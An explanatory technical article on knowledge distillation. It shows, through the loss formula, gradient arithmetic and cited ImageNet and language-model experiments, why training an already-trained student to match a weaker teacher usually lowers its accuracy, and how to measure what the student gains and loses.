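# Why Naive Distillation from a Weaker Teacher Degrades a Stronger Student

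## Distillation, and what changes when the student is the better model

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers devised it to produce a small student that keeps most of a large teacher's accuracy but needs only a fraction of the computation to run. Nothing in the procedure requires the teacher to be the better model, but when the student already outperforms the teacher, distillation usually lowers the student's accuracy.

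### Scores, probabilities and soft targets

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each possible answer. These numbers, the logits, can take any value, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit for answer k, pₖ is the resulting probability, and T is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary use. Only the gaps between logits matter. Logits of 10, 20 and 30 give exactly the same probabilities as −10, 0 and 10, an example from Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*

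Ordinary training compares the model's predicted probabilities with a label, which assigns probability 1 to the correct answer. Distillation replaces the label with the teacher's probabilities for all the possible answers, called "soft targets". *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph labelled "cat", for which a teacher might assign 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. Unlike the label, the soft target indicates that this cat looks rather like a fox.

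When a teacher is very confident, this extra information is hard to use because nearly all of it is in tiny probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. These probabilities show that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, but they are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Raising the temperature increases them. At T = 20, the 3 gets about half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 about a third as much. For the cat photograph, a temperature of 2 is enough, and the probabilities become roughly 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their ranking.

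Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the transfer set, the collection of inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher. The student then made 206 errors on the test, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias term for "3" was too low. Once that was corrected, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes, although it had never trained on one. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. A student presumably learns a teacher's mistaken resemblances in the same way.

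### Compression, the original purpose

Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced the idea in 2006 under the name "model compression". They started with an ensemble, a group of models that vote or average their predictions. Ensembles are accurate but take a lot of compute to run. They passed unlabelled data through the ensemble, recorded its scores, and trained a single small neural network on the result. According to Ba and Caruana, the small networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

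Hinton and colleagues added the temperature and the name "distillation". On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained without regularization made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at T = 20, its errors fell to 74. They reported a similar gain in speech recognition. One acoustic model classified 58.9% of short audio frames correctly, and averaging the predictions of ten such models raised this to 61.1%. A single model distilled from the ten reached 60.8%.

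In both experiments the teacher was the better model and the student started untrained, so copying the teacher's mistakes was a small drawback. Ba and Caruana write that a student that mimics its teacher perfectly makes "exactly the same predictions and mistakes". A network that would otherwise make 146 errors would therefore make only its teacher's 67.

### The loss

Training works by driving down a number, the loss, that measures how far the model's outputs are from what the engineer wants. The standard distillation loss has two parts:

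L = λ · T² · KL(teacher ‖ student) + (1 − λ) · CE(label, student)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For teacher probabilities pₖ and student probabilities qₖ, it is the sum over all answers of pₖ · log(pₖ / qₖ), and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose a student gives the cat photograph 0.90 for cat, 0.06 for fox, 0.03 for dog and 0.01 for rabbit. Both models are right and the student is more confident, but at T = 1 the divergence from the teacher is about 0.14, and training will lower the student's confidence.

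CE, the cross-entropy with the true label, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct answer. It falls as that probability rises, whatever the teacher's output. The CE term uses the student's probabilities at temperature 1, and the KL term uses both models' probabilities at temperature T. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

The factor T² corrects for the way temperature weakens the gradient, which determines how training changes the model's weights. Dividing the logits by T weakens the gradient, and flattening the two distributions also brings them closer together, which weakens it again. At high temperatures, the teacher's contribution to the gradient therefore shrinks as 1/T². Multiplying by T² keeps the balance between the two parts of the loss roughly steady while an engineer tries different temperatures. Temperature also affects how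 much of the teacher's noise the student learns. At high T the student has to match even the very negative logits, which the teacher's training hardly constrained, while at lower T it can largely ignore them.

The teacher weight λ, from 0 to 1, is the share of the loss that goes to matching the teacher. At λ = 0, the student trains only on labels. Naive distillation sets λ = 1, so the student is trained to match the teacher on every input, with no true labels and no other safeguard. This is appealing in practice because the transfer set needs no labels. But even for compression, Hinton and colleagues found that a small label term helped, because a small student cannot match the soft targets exactly and does better if it errs towards the correct answer.

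Notation varies between papers, so a setting copied from one may have a different meaning here. Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, use λ as a share, as above, but write the student first inside the KL term, which changes the loss because KL divergence is not symmetric. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, call the share α. Fang and colleagues leave the label term at full weight and multiply only the KL term by λ, so their λ corresponds to a share of λ / (1 + λ), and λ = 1 gives an even split rather than naive distillation.

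Fang and colleagues also interpret the loss statistically. The label term acts as the data, and the teacher term acts as a prior, the belief a statistician holds before seeing any data. Under this interpretation, naive distillation keeps the prior and discards the data. This is reasonable if the prior is good, but a teacher that is biased or badly calibrated (its stated probabilities do not match how often it is right) pulls the student towards wrong targets.

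### A student with something to lose

An untrained network choosing among 1,000 categories is right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it gains from nearly anything it learns from a teacher. But suppose a trained student is right on 84% of a test and its teacher on 80%. The inputs that only the student gets right then outnumber those that only the teacher gets right by 4% of the test, regardless of how much their correct answers overlap. If the student copies the teacher, it may therefore lose more correct answers than it gains.

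The loss has no term for preserving what the student could do before. The student's earlier learning is stored only in its initial weights, and training can change all of them. The labels give some indirect protection when λ is below 1, because they agree with the answers the student already had right, but none when λ = 1.

"Weaker" and "stronger" refer here to accuracy on the task in question, not to size, so the same model can be the stronger of a pair on one task and the weaker on another. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, the student, to match one with 4 billion. The smaller model had been through reward-based training on mathematics and averaged 48.8% on four sets of competition problems, against 17.0% for the student. Matching it raised the student's average to 46.5%. On IFBench, a test of following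 instructions, the smaller model was slightly weaker than the student, at 26.0 against 26.3, and the student's score fell to 25.9. Yu and colleagues read this drop as the student absorbing the smaller model's limitations, although 0.4 points is too small to prove much. A single accuracy figure for the whole run can hide a loss on one task.

### Why use a weaker teacher at all

A less accurate model still gets some inputs right that the better one misses. Roth and colleagues compared public classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They found that such inputs made up around 2% of all test images even when the teacher was much less accurate than the student, about twenty times what chance would produce. A student that learned those answers and kept all its own correct ones would gain at most about two percentage points of accuracy without any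 new labelled data, an attractive prospect for anyone with a large collection of old models.

Often there is also no better teacher available. Yu and colleagues point out that the developer of the most capable model in a field has nothing larger to distil from. The best available teacher is often a model of the previous generation, which Lu and Liu describe as smaller than the new student or trained with less computing power. Cost can also lead a developer to use a weaker teacher. Reward-based training is expensive, and the method that Yu and colleagues propose requires running it only on a small model rather than the large one.

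The weaker supervisor may also be a person. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) is about future models whose work people cannot reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. Human judgments of that work would be partly wrong, but they might still be the only supervision available. Burns and colleagues used small language models as stand-ins for the human supervisors and described two possible outcomes of training. The strong model could learn to imitate its supervisor, errors included, "since that is what we would naively train it to do". Or it might already represent the task well from its earlier training, in which case the supervisor would only have to bring out an existing ability. The case for weak supervision of strong models depends on the second possibility, which the naive loss by itself does not favour.

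A more modest reason to use a weaker teacher is to speed up training. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (2026) reports that suitably weaker teachers shortened the training that image models needed to reach a target score in classification, detection and image generation. In some settings, teachers that were too weak removed the speedup or slowed training. A student still working towards a target has less performance to lose than a finished one, so this result gives little reassurance about distilling into a model that is already good.

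Naive distillation from a weaker teacher typically lowers the student's accuracy. Roth and colleagues observed this in 14 of the 15 such pairs they ran on the full ImageNet data. The drop has two components, inherited error and forgetting.

An inherited error is an answer that the student used to get right and now gets wrong in the same way as the teacher. For example, the student used to label a photograph "cat", but now labels it "fox", as the teacher does. Catastrophic forgetting, as described in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), is the abrupt loss of what a network learned earlier, when training on something new changes the weights that the earlier learning depended on. If the student instead labelled the photograph "rabbit", a label neither model gave before, it would not have copied the teacher's answer, and forgetting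 would be the more likely explanation.

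## Predicting the outcome from the loss

We can work out from the loss formula, before running any experiment, where training would end if it fully succeeded and which way each step moves the student. Both give reason to expect that a student that is better than its teacher will get worse.

### The minimum

Take one input, and write pₖ for the teacher's probability of answer k and qₖ for the student's. For every positive number u, log u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = qₖ / pₖ gives

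−KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σₖ pₖ · log(qₖ / pₖ) ≤ Σₖ pₖ · (qₖ / pₖ − 1) = Σₖ qₖ − Σₖ pₖ = 0

The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every answer the same probability. With λ = 1, the loss is the average of this divergence over the transfer set, times T². Suppose the student can represent the teacher, meaning that some setting of its weights reproduces the teacher's probabilities. The minimum loss is then zero, and the student reaches it only by matching the teacher's probabilities on every input in the transfer set. Changing the temperature does not move this minimum, because two models that give the same probabilities at one temperature have the same differences between logits, and so give the same probabilities at every temperature.

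If a student matches its teacher on the test inputs as well as the training inputs, it gives the same answers and so has the same accuracy. The student at 84% would drop to its teacher's 80%, a transfer delta (accuracy after distillation minus accuracy before) of −4 points.

This loss includes neither the truth nor the student's earlier answers, so its minimum is the same for a student that starts at 60% as for one that starts at 84%. Reaching that minimum, at 80%, raises the weaker student's score by 20 points but lowers the stronger student's by 4. A falling loss is therefore no evidence that the run is going well. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) describes how a student whose teacher is wrong keeps getting closer to the teacher but stops getting closer to the truth.

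Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) give a clear example of a student that reached the minimum of the distillation loss in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* They trained a small image network on only 200 handwritten digits, and it reached 84% to 86% accuracy. They then distilled it into an untrained network of the same design, using all 60,000 training digits and up to about 700,000 further images of handwritten characters, without labels. Adding images brought the student closer to its teacher, until the two agreed on over 99% of the test digits and their accuracies differed by no more than the variation between runs. The same network exceeds 99% accuracy when it is trained on all the labelled digits.

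### The gradient

The gradient shows how a single step changes the student. Only the part of the divergence that contains qⱼ depends on the student. At T = 1, log qⱼ = zⱼ − log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), where the z's are the student's logits. Because the teacher's probabilities add up to 1,

KL(teacher ‖ student) = constant − Σⱼ pⱼ · zⱼ + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Differentiating with respect to zₖ, the middle term gives −pₖ and the last term gives exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), which is qₖ. So

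∂KL / ∂zₖ = qₖ − pₖ

The gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it lowers the logit when the student's probability is higher than the teacher's and raises it when the student's probability is lower.

Suppose there are three classes and class 1 is correct. The student assigns them probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), while the teacher assigns (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and so wrongly predicts class 2. The gradient is (0.5, −0.5, 0), so a training step pushes the student away from class 1 and toward class 2. If steps of size 1 acted directly on the logits, the student's probabilities would move to about (0.50, 0.39, 0.12) after one step and (0.36, 0.52, 0.11) after two, at which point the student would also predict class 2. A real step changes weights that other inputs share, so its effect on these probabilities is less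 direct.

Swapping the models makes the student wrong and the teacher right. The gradient is then (−0.5, 0.5, 0), and the step raises the probability of the right answer. The divergence is about 0.63 and the gradient has the same size in both cases, so neither shows whether the teacher is improving the student or making it worse. Only a loss term that uses the true label would favour class 1 in both cases.

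Inputs on which both models are right also produce a gradient. For the cat photograph in the previous section, the gradient for "cat" is 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18. The student's answer remains "cat" even at the minimum of the loss, so a gradient step cannot improve accuracy on this photograph. The step still changes the student's weights, which may affect its answers on other photographs.

### Confidence and temperature

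The gradient is the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities, so a confident mistake by the teacher does more damage than an uncertain one. In the table below, the student always starts at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the teacher is always wrong. The last column shows how far the student's logits move towards the teacher's, as a share of the total distance, before the student's answer becomes wrong. For simplicity, it assumes that they move in a straight line.

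| Teacher's probabilities | Gradient | Answer changes after |
|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | (0.30, −0.25, −0.05) | 91% of the way |
| (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | (0.50, −0.50, 0) | 50% of the way |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | (0.69, −0.78, 0.09) | 21% of the way |

The student switches to the teacher's wrong answer after moving m / (m + n) of the way from its own logits to the teacher's, where m is how far the student's logit for the right answer exceeds its logit for the teacher's answer, and n is how far the teacher's logit for its wrong answer exceeds its logit for the right one. A student that imitates its teacher completely ends up wrong in all three rows. One that stops a third of the way switches to the wrong answer only with the very confident teacher.

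The same arithmetic applies when the teacher corrects the student. If the student is narrowly wrong and the teacher is confidently right, the student soon adopts the teacher's answer. Partial imitation of a weaker teacher could therefore raise accuracy if the teacher is confident mostly when it is right. A teacher that is confidently wrong harms the student from the start.

Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, observed this dependence on the teacher's probabilities in particle physics. Their models classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, as coming from a top quark or something else. They divided the jets of each kind into ten groups by the probability the teacher gave to the true class. Distillation helped in almost every group, but in the lowest group of top-quark jets it pulled the student towards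 the teacher's mistakes. The teacher misclassified about half of those jets, and a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher.

Raising the temperature does not remove the problem. Hinton and colleagues give the gradient at temperature T as (qₖ − pₖ) / T, with both sets of probabilities taken at that temperature. Multiplying the loss by T² makes the gradient T · (qₖ − pₖ). In the three-class example, the gradient on the right answer falls from 0.50 at T = 1 to 0.46 at T = 4 and approaches 0.42 as T grows further, without ever changing sign.

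In the limit of high temperature, the loss becomes the squared difference between the two models' logits, so a gap on a very unlikely answer counts as much as an equal gap on the most likely one. *A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) proves that this equivalence requires both infinite temperature and logits that start with equal means. On a task with many classes, matching all the unlikely ones may be wasted effort. When Roth and colleagues restricted the divergence to the teacher's ten most probable classes out of 1,000, the transfer delta improved by an average of 0.20 points across six pairs of models.

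As T falls below 1, the softened probabilities approach 1 for each model's top answer and 0 for the rest, so the gradient nearly vanishes wherever both models clearly favour the same answer. Where they disagree, the factor T limits the gradient's size. At T = 0.1, the gradient in the three-class example is about (0.1, −0.1, 0), a fifth of its size at T = 1. This fits Roth and colleagues' finding that, in a version of the loss that included true labels, a temperature of 0.1 limited both the damage from weaker teachers and the gains from stronger ones. If a low temperature reduces the damage, the reason may simply be that the student is learning less from the teacher.

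### The reverse form of the divergence

Some methods, especially for language models, use KL(student ‖ teacher), which swaps the two distributions. The proof above also holds for this divergence, so it is zero only when the distributions are equal. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) likewise state that the teacher's distribution is the minimiser if the student can represent it. They warn that matching a weak teacher may therefore limit the student to the teacher's level of performance.

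The two forms share a minimum only when the student can reproduce the teacher exactly. Otherwise, the best compromise depends on which form the engineer chose. The usual form heavily penalises the student for giving almost no probability to an answer that has high probability under the teacher. The reverse form penalises it for giving probability to answers that have very low probability under the teacher.

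The route differs even when the minimum is the same. Differentiating the reverse form gives

∂KL(student ‖ teacher) / ∂zₖ = qₖ · (log(qₖ / pₖ) − KL(student ‖ teacher))

For the three-class example, this is about (0.44, −0.38, −0.06), which again pushes the right answer down. But the reverse form moves a very confident student more slowly. If the student starts at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) with the same teacher, the gradient on the right answer is 0.78 with the usual form and only about 0.10 with the reverse form. The reverse form should therefore protect answers the student is nearly certain of in a short run, but not in a run that reaches the minimum.

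### How far real students get

Assuming that a student will fully imitate its teacher overestimates the accuracy lost in a typical short run. Roth and colleagues trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Their published accuracies show that in the 14 weaker-teacher pairs that lost accuracy on full ImageNet, the student lost between 8% and 33% of the accuracy gap between the two models, with a median of about 17%. The largest drop was 1.57 points, for a student at 84.57% with a teacher at 79.09%. A perfect copy of the teacher would have lost 5.48 points. In the one pair that did not lose accuracy, the same student gained 0.23 points from a teacher only 0.28 points weaker.

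The damage can exceed the gap between the models, however. One student in the same experiments lost 0.71 points although its teacher was 0.90 points better. It would have improved if it had reached the minimum of the loss, but a student can lose accuracy before then for reasons unrelated to the teacher's accuracy.

In practice, students don't fully imitate their teachers, partly because the number and size of training steps are limited. A student with a different architecture from its teacher may also have no setting of its weights that reproduces the teacher exactly, and a very small student may not come close. Agarwal and colleagues found that a student with about a thousand parameters was as far from its teacher after distillation as the same network trained without a teacher. A stronger student seldom lacks capacity, since it is often the larger model. Researchers were more surprised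 that the optimisation is hard even when a perfect solution exists, which also keeps students from matching their teachers.

Stanton and colleagues established this in 2021. They measured fidelity, or how closely a student matches its teacher, mainly by agreement, the share of inputs on which both models give the same top answer. Their loss contained no true labels, but their students started untrained. After succeeding with handwritten digits, they tried to distill a 56-layer network, trained on small photographs in 100 categories, into a student with the same architecture. Even with up to 50,000 synthetic images added to the transfer set, agreement on the test images stayed below 80%.

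They then tested possible explanations. Doubling the student's depth added only two to three points of agreement, so a lack of capacity was not the main cause. Other ways of altering and extending the transfer images brought agreement with a five-network teacher to 86% at best. Results were similar for a different type of network, for ImageNet, and for classifying film reviews.

The students did not match their teachers even on the inputs they trained on. In a simpler experiment with a 20-layer network, agreement on the transfer set was 78.95% after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the blend, training settled on a poor solution. When they made up three-eighths, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A solution that matched the teacher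 perfectly existed in every case, but training found it only when the student started close enough to the teacher's weights.

A student already trained separately presumably also starts far from its teacher's weights, and would be similarly hard to turn into a copy. If the student and teacher began as the same pretrained model, their weights may be much closer. The forecast of full imitation is more credible for such a pair, although these experiments did not test that case.

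### Fidelity and accuracy

A student with incomplete fidelity to its teacher can be more or less accurate than the teacher. If the two disagree on 15% of inputs, their accuracy can differ by up to 15 points, depending on whether the student corrects the teacher's mistakes or makes new ones.

In Stanton and colleagues' 56-layer networks, low-fidelity students were more accurate than their teacher, and their accuracy fell towards the teacher's as fidelity rose. They point out that a student can outperform its teacher only by failing to match it. When they replaced the teacher with a more accurate ensemble of three networks, higher fidelity brought slightly higher accuracy. By the same logic, better optimisation should make naive distillation from a weaker teacher more harmful.

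Later work also found that fidelity is incomplete, but reached a different conclusion about how it relates to accuracy. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement between identical networks again never reached 100%, but students whose agreement rose more also gained more accuracy from distillation, across several datasets and amounts of training data.

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found little connection between how closely a student language model matched its teacher and how accurate it was. They distilled larger models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared the final answers and the wording of the reasoning. On six sets of mathematics problems, agreement on final answers had either no significant correlation with the student's accuracy or a negative one, as low as −0.63.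 Similarity of reasoning did not predict accuracy either. Student size may explain part of the negative correlation, because larger students were more capable and also agreed less with their teachers after distillation.

Students copied their teachers enough for a bad teacher to lower their performance, even though the degree of copying did not predict which student would do best. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to a teacher's logits, one student's mathematics score fell from 55.87% to 5.85%. Using a teacher that had not trained on the task lowered student performance by up to 40%.

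Raw agreement can also mislead, because two good models agree on many inputs by both being right. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with one distilled from a different, independently trained teacher. Students of other teachers often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did, so a fair measure of copying has to subtract the agreement that would exist without it.

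*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares distilled students with controls, using 4,189 models trained on images, sound and text, always with some weight on true labels. One control was trained on labels alone. Another used the distillation loss, but with equal probabilities for every class in place of the teacher's outputs. When students copied their teachers more than marginally, agreement usually rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. This is partly because independent models already agree on many inputs that both get right, which leaves less agreement to gain there. Even so, much of the agreement that distillation adds can be shared error.

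Their image experiments also suggest when a student will inherit its teacher's errors. With teachers that had reached 99.98% accuracy on their training images, the student's agreement with their wrong test answers rose by about 0.2 points. Other teachers had trained on heavily altered images and reached only 84% on the training set, although they did better on the test set. When matching these teachers made up 90% of the loss, agreement with their wrong answers rose by about 12 points. The first teachers probably passed on fewer errors because a teacher's outputs on images it has memorised are almost the same as the labels. Checking the teacher's accuracy on the transfer set as well as the test set therefore helps predict inherited errors.

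Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced copying, whereas Stanton and colleagues found that a temperature of 4 increased agreement. A difference in their losses may explain this. Mason-Williams and colleagues' formula has no T² factor, so raising the temperature also weakens the teacher's influence relative to the labels.

A student that copies its teacher's errors does not necessarily become less accurate overall. In all 30 of Agarwal and colleagues' teacher–student pairs, distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's and made the student repeat more of the teacher's false positives, but it also removed more false positives than it added. Even the weakest teacher improved two kinds of student that, when trained alone, were more accurate than the teacher. However, those students started untrained, and 30% of their loss came from true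 labels. Neither condition holds when an engineer naively distils into a model that is already trained.

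## Measuring what the student gained and lost

A student whose accuracy falls by 0.6 points on a test of 1,000 inputs gets six fewer answers right. It may have lost six correct answers and gained none, or lost 16 and gained ten. The transfer delta is −0.6 points in both cases, but in the second the student learned something from the teacher, and a gentler method might keep those ten answers while losing fewer others. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer needs both models' answers to every test input before training, and the student's answers again afterwards.

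### Four groups of inputs

Before training, each test input belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether only the teacher, only the student, both, or neither gets it right. Here is an example with 1,000 inputs.

| Group | Inputs | Effect on the student's score if it copies every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 0 |
| Student-only correct | 80 | −80 |
| Teacher-only correct | 25 | +25 |
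| Both wrong | 130 | 0 |

The student scores 765 + 80 = 845 and the teacher 765 + 25 = 790. If the student imitated the teacher fully, it would lose 80 correct answers and gain 25, a net loss of 55, which is the gap between the two scores.

In practice, a student copies its teacher only in part. Suppose this one picks up 40% of the 25 correct answers that only the teacher had and loses 20% of the 80 that only the student had. The net change is 10 − 16 = −6, and its score falls to 839. The score falls even though the rate of gain is twice the rate of loss, because the student had more than three times as many answers to lose as to gain.

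In general, write A for the number of teacher-only correct inputs and B for the number of student-only correct inputs. If the student gains a share g of the A inputs and loses a share l of the B inputs, then

change in score = g · A − l · B

The student improves only if g / l is greater than B / A, which is 3.2 in the example. Even if it learned all 25 of the teacher's answers, it would get worse overall if it lost more than 31% of its own 80.

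If the rates of gain and loss both equal r, the student's score changes by −r · (B − A), where B − A is the student's lead over the teacher. With a weaker teacher, equal rates therefore always lower the student's score, by a fraction r of its lead. At 20% each, the student in the example gains 5 and loses 16, a net loss of 11, which is a fifth of its lead of 55. If the two models swapped roles, the student would start at 790 and gain 11 at the same rates.

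The required ratio rises quickly as the teacher gets weaker. Roth and colleagues report about 2% teacher-only correct for a much weaker teacher. If the student leads that teacher by 5 points, it has 7% student-only correct and must learn at 3.5 times the rate at which it forgets to break even. The ratio is 6 for a 10-point lead and 11 for a 20-point lead.

The formula leaves out the other two groups, where answers can also change. The both-right group is usually by far the largest, so even a low rate of loss there matters. One percent of 765 is about 8 inputs, more than the whole net loss in the example. The teacher gives the right answer on these inputs, so copying the teacher's answers cannot explain the losses. In the both-wrong group, the student may switch to the right answer or to the teacher's wrong answer. Switching to the teacher's wrong answer does not affect accuracy, but it raises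 the agreement with the teacher's wrong answers that Mason-Williams and colleagues measured, because their figure pools the both-wrong and student-only correct groups. A useful record therefore includes a separate count of right answers after training for each of the four groups, along with the student's new answer wherever it lost a correct one.

The term "negative flip" has two published meanings. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which is about replacing one version of a model with the next, defines it as an input that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Roth and colleagues use it for an input that the student gets right and the teacher gets wrong. A "negative flip rate" of 8% could therefore mean that the student went from right to wrong on 8% of the test inputs during training, or that 8% were at risk before training started because the teacher got them wrong.

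### Lucky guesses and small samples

On multiple-choice questions, some of these changes are only guesses that came out differently. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, derive a correction. They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. If accuracy is a before training and b after it, the share of questions that flip from right to wrong by luck alone is

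(1 − a) · (1 − b) / (k − 1)

The same share flips from wrong to right by luck. If the 1,000 inputs were questions with four options, a would be 0.845 and b 0.839, and the formula would give about 8 lucky flips in each direction. Guessing could then account for half of the 16 lost answers and most of the 10 gained ones. The net change would still be −6, because the correction subtracts the same number from losses and gains. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the correction is negligible.

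The assumption that guesses are independent is doubtful for a short training run. A student whose weights have barely changed will probably repeat many of its earlier guesses, which makes the formula subtract too much. The assumption is more plausible for language models that sample their answers at random, as those in Harmon and colleagues' tests did.

They also read individual answers and found that some of the apparent forgetting came from the answer format. Some models trained on programming data gave a number instead of an option's letter, so the scoring software marked them wrong. Anyone who distils a language model should read a sample of the answers newly marked wrong before concluding that the model has lost the knowledge.

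The size of the test set matters too. If training had no real effect on accuracy, each changed input would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the standard error of the net change would be about the square root of gains plus losses. For ten gains and 16 losses on 1,000 inputs, the standard error is 5.1 inputs, so a net loss of 6 is weak evidence of harm. At the same rates, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would give a net loss of 300 with a standard error of only 36. The net loss would reach two standard errors at about 2,900 inputs.

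A large test set does not remove the variation between training runs. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ten students at each setting, and their published errors for photographs of house numbers imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 points between runs. Those students started untrained. A student that starts from trained weights and takes small steps should vary less, but a single run that scores 0.2 points lower is still weak evidence of a loss.

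### Four hundred pairs of trained models

Roth and colleagues ran the largest direct test of naive distillation between models that were already trained. They chose 20 students (72.07% to 84.53% accuracy) and 20 teachers (71.60% to 86.64%) from a public library of ImageNet classifiers. Both sets included convolutional networks, transformers and multilayer perceptrons. They tested all 400 pairings. In each pairing, the student trained for 20 epochs on a tenth of the ImageNet training data, 130 images per category, with only the teacher's outputs as targets.

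A run counted as a success if the student ended up more accurate than it began. The success rate was 32.5%, apparently the median over the 20 students, so a typical student improved with only six or seven of its 20 teachers. The teacher was the stronger model in 213 of the 400 pairs, according to the reported accuracies, so many stronger teachers must also have failed to improve their students.

A poor choice of learning rate does not explain the degradation. Before the main experiment, Roth and colleagues tried four learning rates, from 0.01 down to 0.00001, on 33 randomly chosen teacher-student pairs, and the average transfer delta was negative at every rate. Adding a loss term on the true labels raised the median success rate to just over 40%, and a method from continual learning raised it to 92.5%.

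Roth and colleagues also plotted what each student gained against what it lost. A diagonal line marks equal gains and losses, and students below it ended up less accurate. With naive distillation, most pairs with low-accuracy teachers fell below the line. The axes, presumably in percent, run to about 8 for losses and about 3 for gains for convolutional students, and to about 8 and about 4 for transformers. The MLP students did better, with gains of up to about 10 and losses of up to about 6, perhaps because several started at low accuracy and had more to learn. The changes in individual answers can thus be several times larger than the change in accuracy.

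### Results on the full ImageNet data

Roth and colleagues then used all the ImageNet training data, with eight students and four teachers. The table gives each pair's transfer delta in percentage points, with each model's original accuracy in brackets.

| Student | CoaT-lite-mini (79.09%) | ResMLP-36 (79.77%) | SWSL-ResNeXt101 (84.29%) | VOLO-D2 (85.19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiT-XS (78.19%) | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.54 | +0.43 |
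| ResMLP-24 (80.76%) | −0.26 | −0.16 | +0.58 | +0.43 |
| SeNet154 (81.23%) | −0.32 | −0.20 | +0.38 | −0.07 |
| Mixer-B16 (82.30%) | −1.07 | −0.64 | +0.32 | +0.22 |
| PiT-B (82.44%) | −0.74 | −0.24 | +1.16 | +1.42 |
| ResNetV2 (82.80%) | −0.56 | −0.23 | +0.34 | +0.11 |
| XCiT-P16 (82.89%) | −0.88 | −0.55 | +0.95 | +1.40 |
| ConvNeXt (84.57%) | −1.57 | −1.10 | +0.23 | +0.41 |

The teachers CoaT-lite-mini and ResMLP-36 are weaker than every student except PiT-XS. In all 14 pairs where one of them taught a stronger student, the student got worse, by 0.16 to 1.57 points and by 0.61 on average. The largest loss, ConvNeXt's with CoaT-lite-mini, was about 29% of the accuracy gap between the two models. In the only other pair with a weaker teacher, SWSL-ResNeXt101 taught ConvNeXt, and the student gained slightly. Those two models are so close in accuracy that each gets right almost as many examples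 the other misses.

The student gained between 0.11 and 1.42 points in 15 of the 17 pairs where the teacher was stronger. The exceptions were SeNet154 with VOLO-D2 and PiT-XS with CoaT-lite-mini.

Among the weaker-teacher pairs, the damage generally grew with the student's lead over the teacher, as the equal-rates formula predicts. CoaT-lite-mini, which is 0.68 points less accurate than ResMLP-36, did more harm to every student. With either teacher, ConvNeXt, the best student, lost the most, and ResMLP-24, which had the smallest lead, lost the least. The lead is not the only influence, however, because Mixer-B16 had a smaller lead than ResNetV2 over both teachers but lost about twice as much with CoaT-lite-mini and nearly three times as much with ResMLP-36.

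An average over teachers can hide the harm done by weaker ones. PiT-B gained 0.40 points on average across its four teachers, even though both teachers weaker than it made it worse. Someone choosing a single teacher needs the result for that teacher and student, or at least separate averages for teachers weaker and stronger than the student.

Half of the 32 pairs improved, compared with a success rate of 32.5% on the smaller transfer set. The larger set may have helped, but the selection of models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

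The effects are small, and Roth and colleagues report one figure per pair, with no spread over repeated runs. A single loss of 0.16 or 0.20 points could be noise. Noise is a poor explanation for losses in 14 of 15 pairs, though these results are not fully independent because the same few models appear in several pairs.

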